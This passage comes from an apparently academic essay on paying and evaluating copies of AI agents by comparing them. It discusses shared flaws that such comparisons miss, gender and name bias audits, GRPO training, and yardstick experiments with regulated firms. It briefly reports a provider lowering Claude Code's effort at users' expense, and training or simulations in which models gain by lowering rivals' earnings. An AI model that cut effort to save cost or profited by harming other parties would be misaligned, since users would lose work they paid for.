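*Incentive-Responsive Agents* provides some experimental support for this. It reports 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks with checkable results. Adding incentives to the wording of the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though an experiment of this size could miss a small one. A policy that changed the resources an agent received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The paper treats such resources as an incentive if an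 agent can earn or lose them, but the improvement could also have occurred without any motivation, since a model with more resources can solve harder problems.

Other researchers model AI agents as if they responded to payment. Ray, for example, assumes that agents keep learning and adjust their behavior to increase rewards and reduce penalties. If each copy learned from its own pay, a comparison could affect its behavior, but the copies would gradually stop being identical. If the provider instead pooled what they learned and updated the shared weights, the copies would remain identical and their improvements would cancel out in the comparison.

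Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) go further in *Teaming Up with AI*, arguing that it is plausible and useful to model an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task. They acknowledge that this rests partly on conflating agents with their providers, typically profit-seeking companies. An agent might take on its provider's priorities through design or training.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had become worse at complex engineering tasks. They report that its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its effort setting defaulted to medium. They interpret these changes as increasing the provider's profit at users' expense, although they also mention the aim of using fewer tokens and responding faster.

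This shows how a company can change the effort of all copies of its agent through a default setting. It is better evidence about providers than about agents, because it does not show that any copy of Claude Code wanted to save money. Users who compared their results only with one another would have seen little change in their relative positions.

Kolt's argument and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, because a copy may be indifferent to money while the provider is not. Incentives can still help when a copy lacks competence, since the provider can buy competence with more training, better tools or more computing, but the payment has to depend on m.

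Users can respond to comparisons too, and they control some of what the comparison measures. A buyer who learns that others paid less can raise her spending limit more slowly next time, or give her copy a tool for looking up past sale prices. These choices are included in dᵢ, the part of a copy's behavior that differs from its peers'.

This makes relative pay suitable for people who write instructions for copies. Suppose a company has ten purchasing officers who all use the same model to buy office supplies in the same market, and none of them can retrain it. As long as they choose their instructions separately, a bonus based on comparing their results would reward how well they instructed the model, which they can improve.

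### Comparing rival providers

One repair is to add copies of other companies' models to the comparison. This works only partly if the provider's own copies remain in the average. Suppose a provider supplies a of the n compared copies, and an improvement to its model saves each of their users another $45. The deviation of each of its copies then rises by

$45 · (n − a)/(n − 1)

The fraction is the share of a copy's peers that come from other providers. If there are 1,000 copies and pay is a tenth of the deviation, the provider earns these amounts from the improvement.

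| Copies the provider supplies | Extra pay per copy | Extra pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 100 | $4.05 | $405 |
| 500 | $2.25 | $1,126 |
| 900 | $0.45 | $405 |
| 1,000 | $0 | $0 |

A provider with 900 copies earns no more from the improvement than one with 100, although it helps nine times as many buyers. The incentive is weakest where one company dominates the market.

The solution is to leave out all of a provider's copies when calculating the standard for any one of them. The dominant provider would then be compared only with its rivals' 100 copies and would earn $4.50 on each of its own 900, or $4,050 in total. Shleifer's rule needs the same change if one owner holds several water companies, so that the price for each depends only on companies with other owners.

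In principle, two providers are enough for this to work. Each takes the other's quality as given, so each gains by improving its own model. If both improve equally, the buyers get the benefit and neither provider is paid more, just as the water companies all reach $6 and earn no profit.

The comparison still needs similar tasks and prices from the same market. It also needs providers that decide independently, and two companies that build on the same underlying model may not. If rival models share a weakness, it cancels out of this comparison too.

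### Paying for results directly

Buyers can also pay for each copy's own saving instead of comparing copies. If they pay $1 plus a tenth of the saving for each copy, the provider earns $1,500 when the average saving is $5 and $6,000 when it is $50. The provider therefore gains $4,500 from an improvement that earned it nothing extra under relative pay.

The drawback is that the provider's pay depends on luck again. Over 1,000 purchases the copies' individual luck almost averages out, but the common shock does not. If a transit strike raises all prices by $25 and the buyers measure savings against last month's price, the provider loses $2,500. How much this matters depends on how well the provider can bear risk. A large company that sells its service in many cities can tolerate a bad week in one of them much better than a salesperson can tolerate a bad month. Since the main reason for relative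 pay is to protect agents from risk, the case for it is weaker here.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend paying by outcome instead of using current pricing. They argue that charging by the token can encourage long-winded answers, and that a flat subscription can encourage lower quality to save costs. Their example is Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses, which suggests paying a recruitment agent a set amount for each candidate it successfully screens and another for each successful hire.

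They also describe a calculation in which a user wants the provider to choose GPT-4o over two cheaper models but cannot see which one it used. The user can check an answer's length for free, or pay to compare it with a reference answer from another advanced model. Under the best contract, she pays the provider $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. She inspects short answers and pays $0.47 if they compare well with the reference. She does 14% better than under the closest simpler contract, which bases payment only on length. The probabilities come from benchmark data, and the contract wasn't tested on a real provider. The reference answer matters because it gives the user a standard that doesn't come from the copies she is judging.

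### When joint pay is the safer choice

Joint performance evaluation does the opposite of relative evaluation and pays an agent more when its peers also do well. Older theory recommends it when, for example, agents can help each other or their efforts reinforce each other. In *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, Kambhampati (2024) argues for joint pay without these reasons, assuming that the agents work separately and that their luck is unrelated.

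The principal knows some of the actions available to the agents but worries about others she has not thought of. For example, a sales manager knows that her staff can follow the company's script, but not all the easier ways they might depart from it. The principal judges each contract by its worst-case performance. She and the agents are risk-neutral, and she cannot fine them.

In one of his examples, scaled up to dollars, two agents can each produce $100 for certain at a personal cost of $25. The principal pays each of them $50 for a success, so an agent gains $25 by working. He would switch to an effortless method if it succeeded more than half the time, since his expected gain would then be more than $25. In the worst case, the method succeeds barely more than half the time, and the principal earns $25 per agent.

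Now suppose she pays the $50 only if both agents succeed. As long as the other agent works, shirking is just as tempting as before. But if both switch to the effortless method, they both succeed only a quarter of the time, so she pays each of them an average of $12.50. Her worst-case profit rises to $37.50 per agent.

Relative pay doesn't offer this protection. If she pays a successful agent $60 when the other fails and $40 when the other succeeds, her worst case is again $25. When the agents shirk, they fail more often, so a successful agent is more likely to get the $60 and her average payment for a success rises.

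Kambhampati proves that some joint contract beats every independent contract under a wide range of assumptions about how agents behave. He also proves that the best symmetric contract must be a joint one when there are two agents who have the same possible actions and each either succeeds or fails. This result assumes that the agents settle on the equilibrium the principal prefers. Joint pay can encourage free riding, because an agent whose peers do badly has less to gain from his own success. The contract in the general proof is therefore more cautious than the one in the example.

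Copies of one model fit some of these assumptions. They have the same possible actions, and a buyer can hardly list every shortcut a model might take. However, a single provider chooses for all of them. The right-hand column below extends the example to this case by assuming that the provider makes the same choice for both copies and bears the cost of their work. This extension is not one of Kambhampati's results.

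| Payment for a success | Worst case, two separate agents | Worst case, one provider |
|---|---|---|
| $50 regardless of the other | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| $60 if the other fails, $40 if it succeeds | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| $50 if the other succeeds, otherwise nothing | $37.50 | $45.70 |

Joint pay works better with one provider because the provider takes into account that poor work by one copy also costs it the other copy's bonus. The provider shirks under joint pay only if the effortless method succeeds more than about 71% of the time, but under relative pay the threshold is about 28%, because each copy's failure raises what the provider can earn from the other.

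The assumption that agents' luck is unrelated fits copies worst. A transit strike makes many copies fail together, and under joint pay the provider would then lose money twice, once for each copy's own failure and again for its peers' failures. The buyers could reduce this problem by first adjusting the results for market prices, using sales in which the model was not involved.

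## Which faults a comparison among copies can and cannot reveal

Adjusting for market prices requires telling a rise in the market from a weakness in the model. Comparing the prices the copies themselves pay can't separate the two, no matter how many copies there are. It can reveal a fault that affects only some copies, although one deal per user is often too little data to be confident about it.

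### Splitting a result into six terms

Let xᵢ again be the number of dollars that copy i saved compared with a reference price, here last month's $150. It is the sum of six terms, and a term is negative if it costs the user money:

xᵢ = q + f + c + uᵢ + hᵢ + eᵢ

The model's quality q is what a copy would save in a normal market if nothing were wrong with it. The shared flaw f is a defect of the model that reduces every compared copy's savings by the same amount, and c is the common shock. The other three terms, which differ from copy to copy, are the effect of the user's instructions uᵢ, a local fault hᵢ such as a corrupted memory or a faulty server, and individual noise eᵢ, which includes the model's random choice of words.

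As before, subtracting the peer average leaves only what differs between copies:

Dᵢ = (uᵢ − ū) + (hᵢ − h̄) + (eᵢ − ē)

The bars stand for averages over copy i's peers.

| Term | Value in the bicycle example | What remains after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality, q | $0 (a sound copy pays the market price) | Nothing |
| Shared flaw, f | −$5 | Nothing |
| Common shock, c | −$20 | Nothing |
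| Instructions, uᵢ | −$10 for a buyer in a hurry | The difference from the peers' average |
| Local fault, hᵢ | −$30 for one copy | The difference from the peers' average |
| Individual noise, eᵢ | Standard deviation of $10 | All of it, plus a little of the peers' noise |

*Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024) describes how quality can disappear in this way among people. A manager hires two employees with the same unknown ability and gives them unrelated tasks. He promises to tell future employers only the difference between their results. Their ability cancels out of that difference, so neither gains anything by working hard to appear able. Yildirim's remedy is to report individual or combined results, which still reflect ability. But his example has no market that moves both results, whereas the combined result of 1,000 bicycle purchases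 reflects both the model's ability and the transit strike.

### Why more copies do not help

The copies paid $175 on average, $25 more than last month's price, and the buyer attributed the whole rise to the strike. But the strike may have raised prices by only $20, with every copy overpaying by $5 because the model reveals its spending limit too early. All 1,000 prices would be the same under either explanation.

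For any values of f and c, adding some amount δ to f and subtracting it from c leaves every xᵢ unchanged, because f and c affect the results only through their sum. Any set of results is therefore exactly as likely under the new values as under the old ones, so no calculation on the results can favor one pair over the other. Using more copies gives a more precise estimate of q + f + c but no information about how to divide that total. The same argument applies to q and f, so the copies' results also cannot show whether a model is mediocre or is a good model with a defect.

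Prior knowledge helps a little. Suppose the buyer believes that common shocks and shared flaws follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of $30 and $5 respectively, and that a sound copy pays the market price. She should then attribute about 68 cents of the $25 rise to a flaw, a fraction of 5²/(5² + 30²). Her uncertainty about the flaw falls from $5.00 to $4.93, and even an unlimited number of copies would not reduce it further.

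Watching the market for longer also helps, but slowly. If the weekly shocks are independent and average out to zero, the mean of 144 weeks has a standard error of $30/12 = $2.50, which makes a $5 flaw just noticeable. But 144 weeks is nearly three years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then. The reference price would also have to come from a source other than the copies' own earlier purchases, since those would contain the same $5 flaw.

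Models can be uniformly bad at bargaining. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano closed at $235,000, the highest price in the bargaining range, in four of six scenarios. The models tested largely ignored which side had the stronger position. If 1,000 buyers used a delegate that always paid the highest price, they would see no outliers when they compared results, and might find the consistency reassuring.

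### One corrupted memory among 1,000 copies

Now suppose one copy also has a corrupted memory, with a false record of what similar bicycles cost, and so overpays by a further $30. It pays $205 before noise, while its peers pay $175 on average, so the comparison shows the full $30.

The $5 loss doesn't appear in any comparison among the copies. It totals $5,000 across the 1,000 users, while the corrupted memory costs $30. An analyst who repaired every copy that stood out would therefore remove $30 of the $5,030 loss and then see nothing left to repair.

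A local fault can also spread until it behaves like a shared flaw. Suppose that k of the 1,000 copies consult a price service that starts returning figures $30 too high. Compared with its peers, each faulty copy then seems to overpay by $30 · (1,000 − k)/999, and each sound copy seems to do better by $30 · k/999.

| Faulty copies | A faulty copy seems to overpay by | A sound copy seems to save |
|---|---|---|
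| 1 | $30.00 | $0.03 |
| 100 | $27.03 | $3.00 |
| 500 | $15.02 | $15.02 |
| 900 | $3.00 | $27.03 |
| 1,000 | $0 | no sound copies |

If 900 of 1,000 copies are faulty, the 100 that work properly stand out, so unusually good results are worth checking as well as bad ones. A chart of all the prices would also help, because it would show two clusters $30 apart where the averages show little. Once every copy has the fault, the chart shows only one cluster and no longer reveals the problem.

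### False alarms and single deals

With noise of $10, a price of $205 is three standard deviations above the average. If prices follow a bell curve, about 13.5 in 10,000 will be at least that high by chance. An analyst who investigates every price above $205 among 1,000 sound copies should therefore expect 1.35 false alarms a week, with a 74% chance of at least one.

The faulty copy triggers this alarm only half the time, because noise moves its price above or below $205. If one copy in 1,000 is faulty, only about 27% of alarms are genuine in the long run. Raising the threshold to $214 cuts the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5%, but the analyst then catches the faulty copy only 19% of the time.

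A single result also doesn't separate the three remaining terms. The analyst can look up the user's instructions, but needs more results from the same copy to tell a persistent fault from luck. Over four purchases, the noise in a copy's average falls to $5 while the fault stays at $30. The analyst can then keep the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 users at 5% and still catch the faulty copy 98% of the time. This assumes that the memory stays corrupted and that luck is independent across purchases.

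Few people buy four bicycles, so the provider could instead rerun the suspicious copy, with the same memory and instructions, against simulated sellers. Researchers who test models do something similar. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) repeated each prompt 100 times to balance cost against the randomness of the answers.

Real prices may not follow a bell curve. Whatever their distribution, at most one result in nine can lie three or more standard deviations from the mean, but that limit would still allow 1,111 alarms in 10,000. In small groups, the test can instead miss extreme results, because an extreme result inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. In a group of ten, no result can lie more than three standard deviations from the group's mean, even if one copy pays a million dollars. The analyst can avoid this by leaving out the copy being judged when calculating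 the standard deviation.

### Flaws that appear only for some users

A flaw in the shared weights doesn't have to affect every user. Suppose the model overpays by $5 only when its user writes in Spanish, and that 200 of the 1,000 buyers do. The average price in Spanish is then $5 higher than in English. Chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of

$10 · √(1/200 + 1/800) ≈ $0.79

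so the flaw is more than six standard errors from zero. The same $5 would be undetectable if it affected all 1,000 users.

The analyst needs to know which buyers wrote in Spanish. Otherwise, the flaw only raises the standard deviation of all prices from $10 to about $10.20, which is too small a change to notice. The two groups also have to be comparable in other ways. If Spanish-speaking buyers mostly live downtown, where the strike had a larger effect, the strike could have caused the gap. An analyst who tests 100 recorded characteristics at the usual 5% level should also expect about five false discoveries.

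Audits avoid the comparability problem by changing one detail and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people in 14 settings, including how much to offer for a bicycle. They used 40 names that Americans associate with a particular race and gender. In most settings the answers depended on the name, and names associated with Black women led to the least favorable results. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as an estimate of the item's value, removed the differences in most cases. A bicycle buyer whose copy can look up past prices may therefore avoid a flaw that affects other users of the same model.

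Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found a similar pattern in more recent models. In the larger of their two experiments, they sent 80,000 queries about job negotiations to four models, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended lower salary targets for women. The average gap was $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

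These gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of individual answers, depending on the model. A woman who compared her own recommendation with a male friend's could easily have attributed the difference to chance. With 20,000 queries per model, even the smallest gap was unmistakable.

A gap between groups reveals only the part of a flaw that differs between them. Born and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the women's salary figures were too low or the men's too high. If a model also told every candidate to ask for $20,000 less than the job was worth, the gap would stay the same. And if only women used the model, there would be no men's figures to compare with theirs.

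### When copies trade with each other

Now suppose that each seller also uses a copy of the model. One bicycle's owner would accept as little as $155 and a buyer would pay up to $195, so the two copies have $40 to divide. An even split, at a price of $175, gives each side $20. If the model has a $5 bias towards sellers, the price rises to $180, and the buyer gains $15 while the seller gains $25.

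Buyers who compare themselves with other buyers would still not detect the bias, because they all pay the extra $5. The average gain over all copies doesn't reveal it either, since that is $20 however the two sides divide the money. But comparing sellers with buyers shows a $10 gap, twice the bias. The trigger is the user's role, which varies among copies and is recorded for every sale.

Copies that trade with each other are also poor controls for one another. A thousand sales between copies produce 2,000 results but only 1,000 prices, so treating the two sides as separate evidence counts each price twice. If a corrupted memory makes the seller's copy accept $30 too little, the buyer's copy will look unusually skillful. An analyst who finds an outlier therefore has to check both copies.

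In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts, and in 2,160 of the negotiations both sides used the same model. Buyers received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, with the Qwen results ranging from 53% to 91%. Liang and Xu caution that buyers and sellers had different prompts, so the shares describe the models under those prompts and may not reflect a built-in bias.

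An equal split is also not necessarily the right standard. In bargaining theory, the side that is more willing to wait should get more. The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in shares due to the factors they varied. Comparing the outcomes with a theoretical equilibrium also revealed a weakness common to both roles. The models took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When delay reduced the value of a deal, this wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. Comparing buyers with sellers would not have revealed this weakness, because both sides lost from the delay.

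*TERMS-Bench* (2026) controls for the opponent by having each model bargain with a program that reacts the same way to every agent. Twelve of 13 models captured more of the gains as sellers than as buyers, although they closed slightly fewer deals as sellers. A gap under these conditions is better evidence of a bias in the model than a gap in an ordinary market would be.

What each side knows can matter as much as its role. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models on sales of inexpensive goods. When only the seller was fully informed, the buyer got more than half of the gains, and when only the buyer was fully informed, the seller did better. All five models showed this pattern, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. An analyst who found a gap between buyers and sellers would therefore need to know what information each side had before calling the gap a bias towards one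 role.

Agents can affect each other's results even if they never deal directly. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight language models ran companies in one simulated market for 500 days. To measure a model's effect, the researchers reran the market with a simple rule-based program in its place. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the program, but its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less than they did with the program in the market. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the program, and its rivals together earned $350,000 more.

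Measured against the peer average, Sol's advantage over the program grows to $163,000, because Sol also reduces its rivals' earnings, while Astra's shrinks to $66,000. A small difference between the two models' own earnings becomes a large one that favors the model that harmed its rivals. These are averages over only three simulated markets, and Sol lowered the market's total earnings in two of them. The companies were also run by different models, not by copies of one.

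### The same cancellation in training

AI developers already compare copies of one model with each other during training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times, and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. How strongly it does so depends on each answer's advantage:

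Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that in a group of G answers, the difference between an answer's reward rᵢ and the group mean is (G − 1)/G times the difference between rᵢ and the average reward of the other answers. GRPO therefore makes the same subtraction as the bicycle buyer, apart from a constant factor. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the result of this subtraction.

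This is usually an advantage in training, because the subtraction removes the effect of a hard prompt, which lowers all the rewards much as the strike raises all the prices. Comparing copies during training can also improve the model they share. If one answer in eight refuses the first counter-offer and gets a better price, training can make every copy more likely to refuse. Relative pay would give the provider no reason to make this change, but the training program makes it directly.

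But the copies have to differ for this to work. If all eight answers fail, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would divide zero by zero, and in practice the update is zero.) The same happens if all eight succeed. When the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group gives no signal is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has about a 66% chance of giving no signal. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 math problems, using the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, compared with 17% of groups of 64. If the model never solves a problem, a group of any size will give no signal.

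The resemblance between such a group and a shared flaw is partial, and it is an observation, not a result from these papers. Unlike bicycle buyers, the developers have a checker that judges each answer by a standard from outside the group, so they can see that all eight answers failed even though the shared failure has no effect on the update.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discards these groups. Its method, dynamic sampling, generates extra answers and drops every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch contains only mixed groups. Adding dynamic sampling to a version of GRPO that already had several other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points. No other change raised the score as much, but the researchers added the changes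 one after another, so the gain may depend on the order.

Dynamic sampling makes each batch more useful, but the model learns nothing from the dropped prompts. It can also require many answers per prompt. At a success rate of p, it takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 answers on average to get at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) reports about 10 answers for a success rate of 10%, and the formula gives about 100 for a rate of 1%. That paper's method uses one answer per prompt and no group. Another drawback, according to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), is that on prompts the model usually fails, dynamic sampling strengthens its avoidance of wrong answers more than its learning from the rare correct ones.

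*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its answers fail. Weaker models fail more often anyway, so this doesn't show that groups of answers that all fail hold training back. Such groups may even help. In one test in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every answer failed in about 90% of groups at the start, yet GRPO did substantially worse when the researchers excluded groups with identical scores. They trained on the same answers several times, and suggest that after the groups with mixed scores had changed the model, the groups with identical scores helped to pull it back towards its earlier behavior.

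Several remedies bring in information from outside the group. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one failed answer with a correct answer the model gave to the same prompt earlier in training. This cannot help with a problem the model has never solved. Bay and Yearick mention a method that compares each reward with a fixed number instead of the group mean, so a group that fails completely still changes the model. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another approach, which calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token.

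In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) connect GRPO with the economic theory of tournaments. They prove that if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as it does when developers reward variety, subtracting the group's mean reward changes the goal of training. GRPO then favors answers that lower the others' rewards.

In one experiment, a model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country and was rewarded for matching the country's actual distribution of opinion. With two answers per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08. Copies that trade with each other also affect each other's rewards, so a provider that used GRPO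 to train them in a shared market could end up teaching them to make money at one another's expense.

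## Evidence from yardsticks applied to people and firms

In theory, a yardstick works well when the parties it compares make their choices independently, and fails when they coordinate. People playing regulated firms in laboratory experiments can do either, so the experiments show how often they manage to coordinate and how much this costs their customers.

### Four yardsticks in a laboratory

Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, had students in the Dutch city of Groningen play the role of local monopolies. In part A, 132 students played in pairs. One firm in each pair served two thirds of the customers and the other one third. In every round, the two students could talk in an anonymous chat before each chose a unit cost from 1 to 20. A regulatory rule then turned the costs into prices. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and from the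 twentieth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to cheat in the final round.

For each unit of output, a student earned the profit, p − c (price minus cost), plus a managerial benefit of c − c²/24. The benefit represents the easier life of a manager who does not press for savings. It peaks at 6 points, when the cost is 12. If both firms choose a cost of 12, the price is 12 under every rule, so profit is zero and each student earns 6 points per unit. Dijkstra and colleagues call this outcome full collusion.

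They compared four rules:

- The uniform rule sets one price for both firms, the average of their costs weighted by size.
- The equal-weight rule uses the plain average.
- The others-only rule is Shleifer's, and sets each firm's price at the other firm's cost.
- The best-practice rule sets both prices at the lower of the two costs.

Without collusion, a firm's best choice depends on how much its own cost counts in its own price. If that weight is v, raising its cost c by one point loses 1 − v points of profit per unit and adds 1 − c/12 points of managerial benefit. These balance at c = 12v. Under the uniform rule, the large firm should therefore choose 8 and the small one 4, which gives a price of 6.67. Under the equal-weight rule, both should choose 6. Under the others-only rule, v is zero, so both should choose the lowest cost the experiment allowed, 1. The prediction for the best-practice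 rule is 12, but it requires a separate argument.

| Rule | Predicted price without collusion | Observed price | Rounds with full collusion | Observed price in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43.4% | 9.76 |
| Equal-weight | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71.2% | 8.59 |
| Others-only | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56.1% | 7.12 |
| Best-practice | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92.0% | 7.11 |

The best-practice rule did worst, although it sounds the most demanding. The lowest-cost firm's price equals its own cost, so it gains nothing by cutting that cost. If both firms have a cost of 12 and one cuts its cost to 11, its price also falls to 11, its profit stays at zero and its managerial benefit falls from 6 to 5.96. Any common cost up to 12 is stable, and 12 gives both firms the highest payoff. They can stay there without an agreement, so the 92% is poor evidence of conspiracy.

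Under the others-only rule, a student whose partner chose 12 could cheat by choosing 1 and earn 11.96 points per unit instead of 6. But if the partner then did the same, both would earn only 0.96 points in every later round. The students kept to 12 more than half the time. The rule's price advantage over the uniform rule should have been 5.67 points, but it was 0.96 and not statistically significant.

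The uniform rule had the least full collusion, perhaps because the small firm gains nothing by agreeing to collude. When both firms compete, the small one has a cost of 4 and a price of 6.67, and earns 6 points per unit, the same as it would earn by colluding. Under the equal-weight rule, both firms earn 4.5 points when they compete, and both gain from an agreement. Pairs under the uniform rule still colluded fully in 43% of rounds, although the standard theory of repeated games predicts that no such agreement would last.

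Prices were higher under the best-practice rule than under any other, although the difference from the equal-weight rule was significant only at the 10% level. Others-only prices were significantly lower than equal-weight prices. Dijkstra and colleagues write that equal-weight prices were significantly higher than uniform ones, but the difference was not significant in the test they report.

Part B, with 423 students, compared the two rules regulators use most, uniform and others-only, in five kinds of industry. The last row of the table below repeats the figures from part A.

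| Market shares | Price, uniform | Price, others-only | Full collusion, uniform | Full collusion, others-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11.00 | 10.48 | 71.7% | 62.8% |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 10.04 | 8.45 | 58.1% | 26.3% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 9.48 | 9.06 | 34.4% | 44.0% |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 10.32 | 10.73 | 56.2% | 73.8% |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 10.76 | 9.80 | 43.4% | 56.1% |

Across all five, the average price was 9.71 under the others-only rule and 10.32 under the uniform rule, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Full collusion occurred in 52.8% of rounds under both rules. The others-only rule produced a lower average because prices in the remaining rounds averaged 7.29, compared with 8.61 under the uniform rule.

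Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the others-only rule is best for consumers. Their evidence is fairly thin and comes mostly from industries with three firms or firms of unequal size. With two equal firms, the price was higher under the others-only rule, though not significantly.

### Two equal firms without a chat

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues had studied that case earlier, in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (2003), and ranked the two rules in the opposite order. In their experiment, students at Tilburg University ran pairs of equal firms for 50 rounds and could not chat, so any collusion had to be tacit. A unit cost of 4 was best for society, while the two firms together earned the most at 20.

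On average, pairs colluded fully in 27.3 of the 50 rounds under the others-only rule and in 11.3 under the uniform rule. If the firms had competed, the others-only rule would have achieved 100% of the possible welfare and the uniform rule 91%. The others-only rule actually achieved 76%, barely more than the 73% that full collusion would give, and the uniform rule achieved 88%.

Potters and colleagues had expected this from the payoffs, because the others-only rule left firms very little when they competed and so gave them a strong reason to collude. Under that rule, a firm earned 144 points a round when both firms competed and 400 when both colluded. Under the uniform rule, it earned 353 points when both competed, so collusion added only 47. A firm that cheated a colluding partner earned more under the others-only rule (544 points compared with 441), but it also lost far more if the agreement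 broke down.

They also suggest that the others-only rule makes it easier to propose collusion without words. A firm that raises its cost under this rule benefits only the other firm, so the other student will almost certainly see it as an offer. Under the uniform rule, the firm also raises its own price, so it may be acting only in its own interest. The responses fit this explanation, since a student whose cost had been the lower of the two raised it by an average of 2.7 in the next round under the others-only rule, compared with 1.3 under the uniform rule.

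Such coordination was slow to develop. Average costs started near 13 under both rules and took 40 rounds to reach 18.4 under the others-only rule. They dropped shortly before the end, as students cheated when others had little time left to retaliate.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions. The only case they share is two equal firms, and there the others-only rule led to worse results in both experiments, although the difference was significant only in Tilburg. The chat in Groningen may have narrowed the gap, because students who could agree on 12 did not need a rule that made signals clear.

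### The value of one water company

Regulators have applied yardsticks to Japanese railways, Norwegian buses and power grids in several European countries. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, efficiency improved or prices fell in several cases, while other schemes were less successful. Water regulation in England and Wales includes an official attempt to calculate the value of a single comparator, which is harder to find elsewhere.

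Ofwat, the water regulator, estimates what each company's service should cost, given characteristics such as the size of its network. It then ranks the companies by how their actual costs compare with the estimates, and bases every company's allowance on the better performers. Each merger leaves Ofwat with fewer companies to compare. *A liquid market for mergers* (Horncastle and Kumbhakar, 2007) discusses a merger that took place when there were 22 companies, and by early 2015 there were 18. For all but the smallest companies, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must therefore consider whether a merger would prejudice Ofwat's ability to make comparisons.

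In April 2015 Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought Bournemouth Water, reducing the number of comparators from 18 to 17. The CMA's *Pennon Group and Bournemouth Water* (2015) distinguishes two ways the merger could do damage, by making comparisons less precise and by weakening the benchmark.

With fewer observations, Ofwat estimates costs less precisely. The CMA estimated that the error band around Ofwat's cost estimate would widen by about 4%, from 4.90% to 5.08%. If Ofwat simply averaged the companies' costs, going from 18 companies to 17 would widen the error by 2.9%, a factor of √(18/17). The CMA's figure is probably larger because Ofwat's model also uses the same few companies to estimate the effects of several characteristics.

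The additional imprecision amounted to about £350,000 a year for the average company and £6.3 million for the industry, which had annual wholesale revenues of about £5.2 billion. The CMA cautioned that £6.3 million is not what customers would lose, because a less precise estimate can be too low as well as too high.

The effect on the benchmark is harder to value. Ofwat had set its standard at the upper quartile, the level that the best quarter of companies reach, and South West and Bournemouth were the two most efficient companies on wholesale costs. Ofwat (2024) argues that more comparators generally produce a tougher standard, because a few very efficient companies are more likely to be among them. But when Pennon bought another company, SES Water, in 2024, Pennon's consultants calculated that the merger would make the standard tougher in at least 80% of the scenarios they tried. Ofwat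 denied that the merger could help it in this way.

Losing a comparator can make the standard tougher even if no company becomes more efficient. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024), about the SES purchase, records both the calculation and Ofwat's explanation of it. The standard is the upper quartile, which depends on how many companies are compared. By the usual formula, the upper quartile of 17 companies is the fifth best. With 16 companies, it lies a quarter of the way from the fifth best to the fourth.

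When Pennon bought Bristol Water in 2021, its consultants estimated that the merger would lower the industry's cost allowance, while Ofwat estimated that the allowance would rise. Ofwat attributed at least 90% of the difference to the number of comparators in the calculation, since the consultants had used 16 and Ofwat had used 17 (CMA, 2022).

In the Bournemouth case, the CMA (2015) provisionally cleared the merger in September, citing the number of different companies that would remain. Ofwat (2015) replied that the harm was relatively small but still significant enough to need a remedy. The CMA (2015) kept to its view and finally cleared the merger in November.

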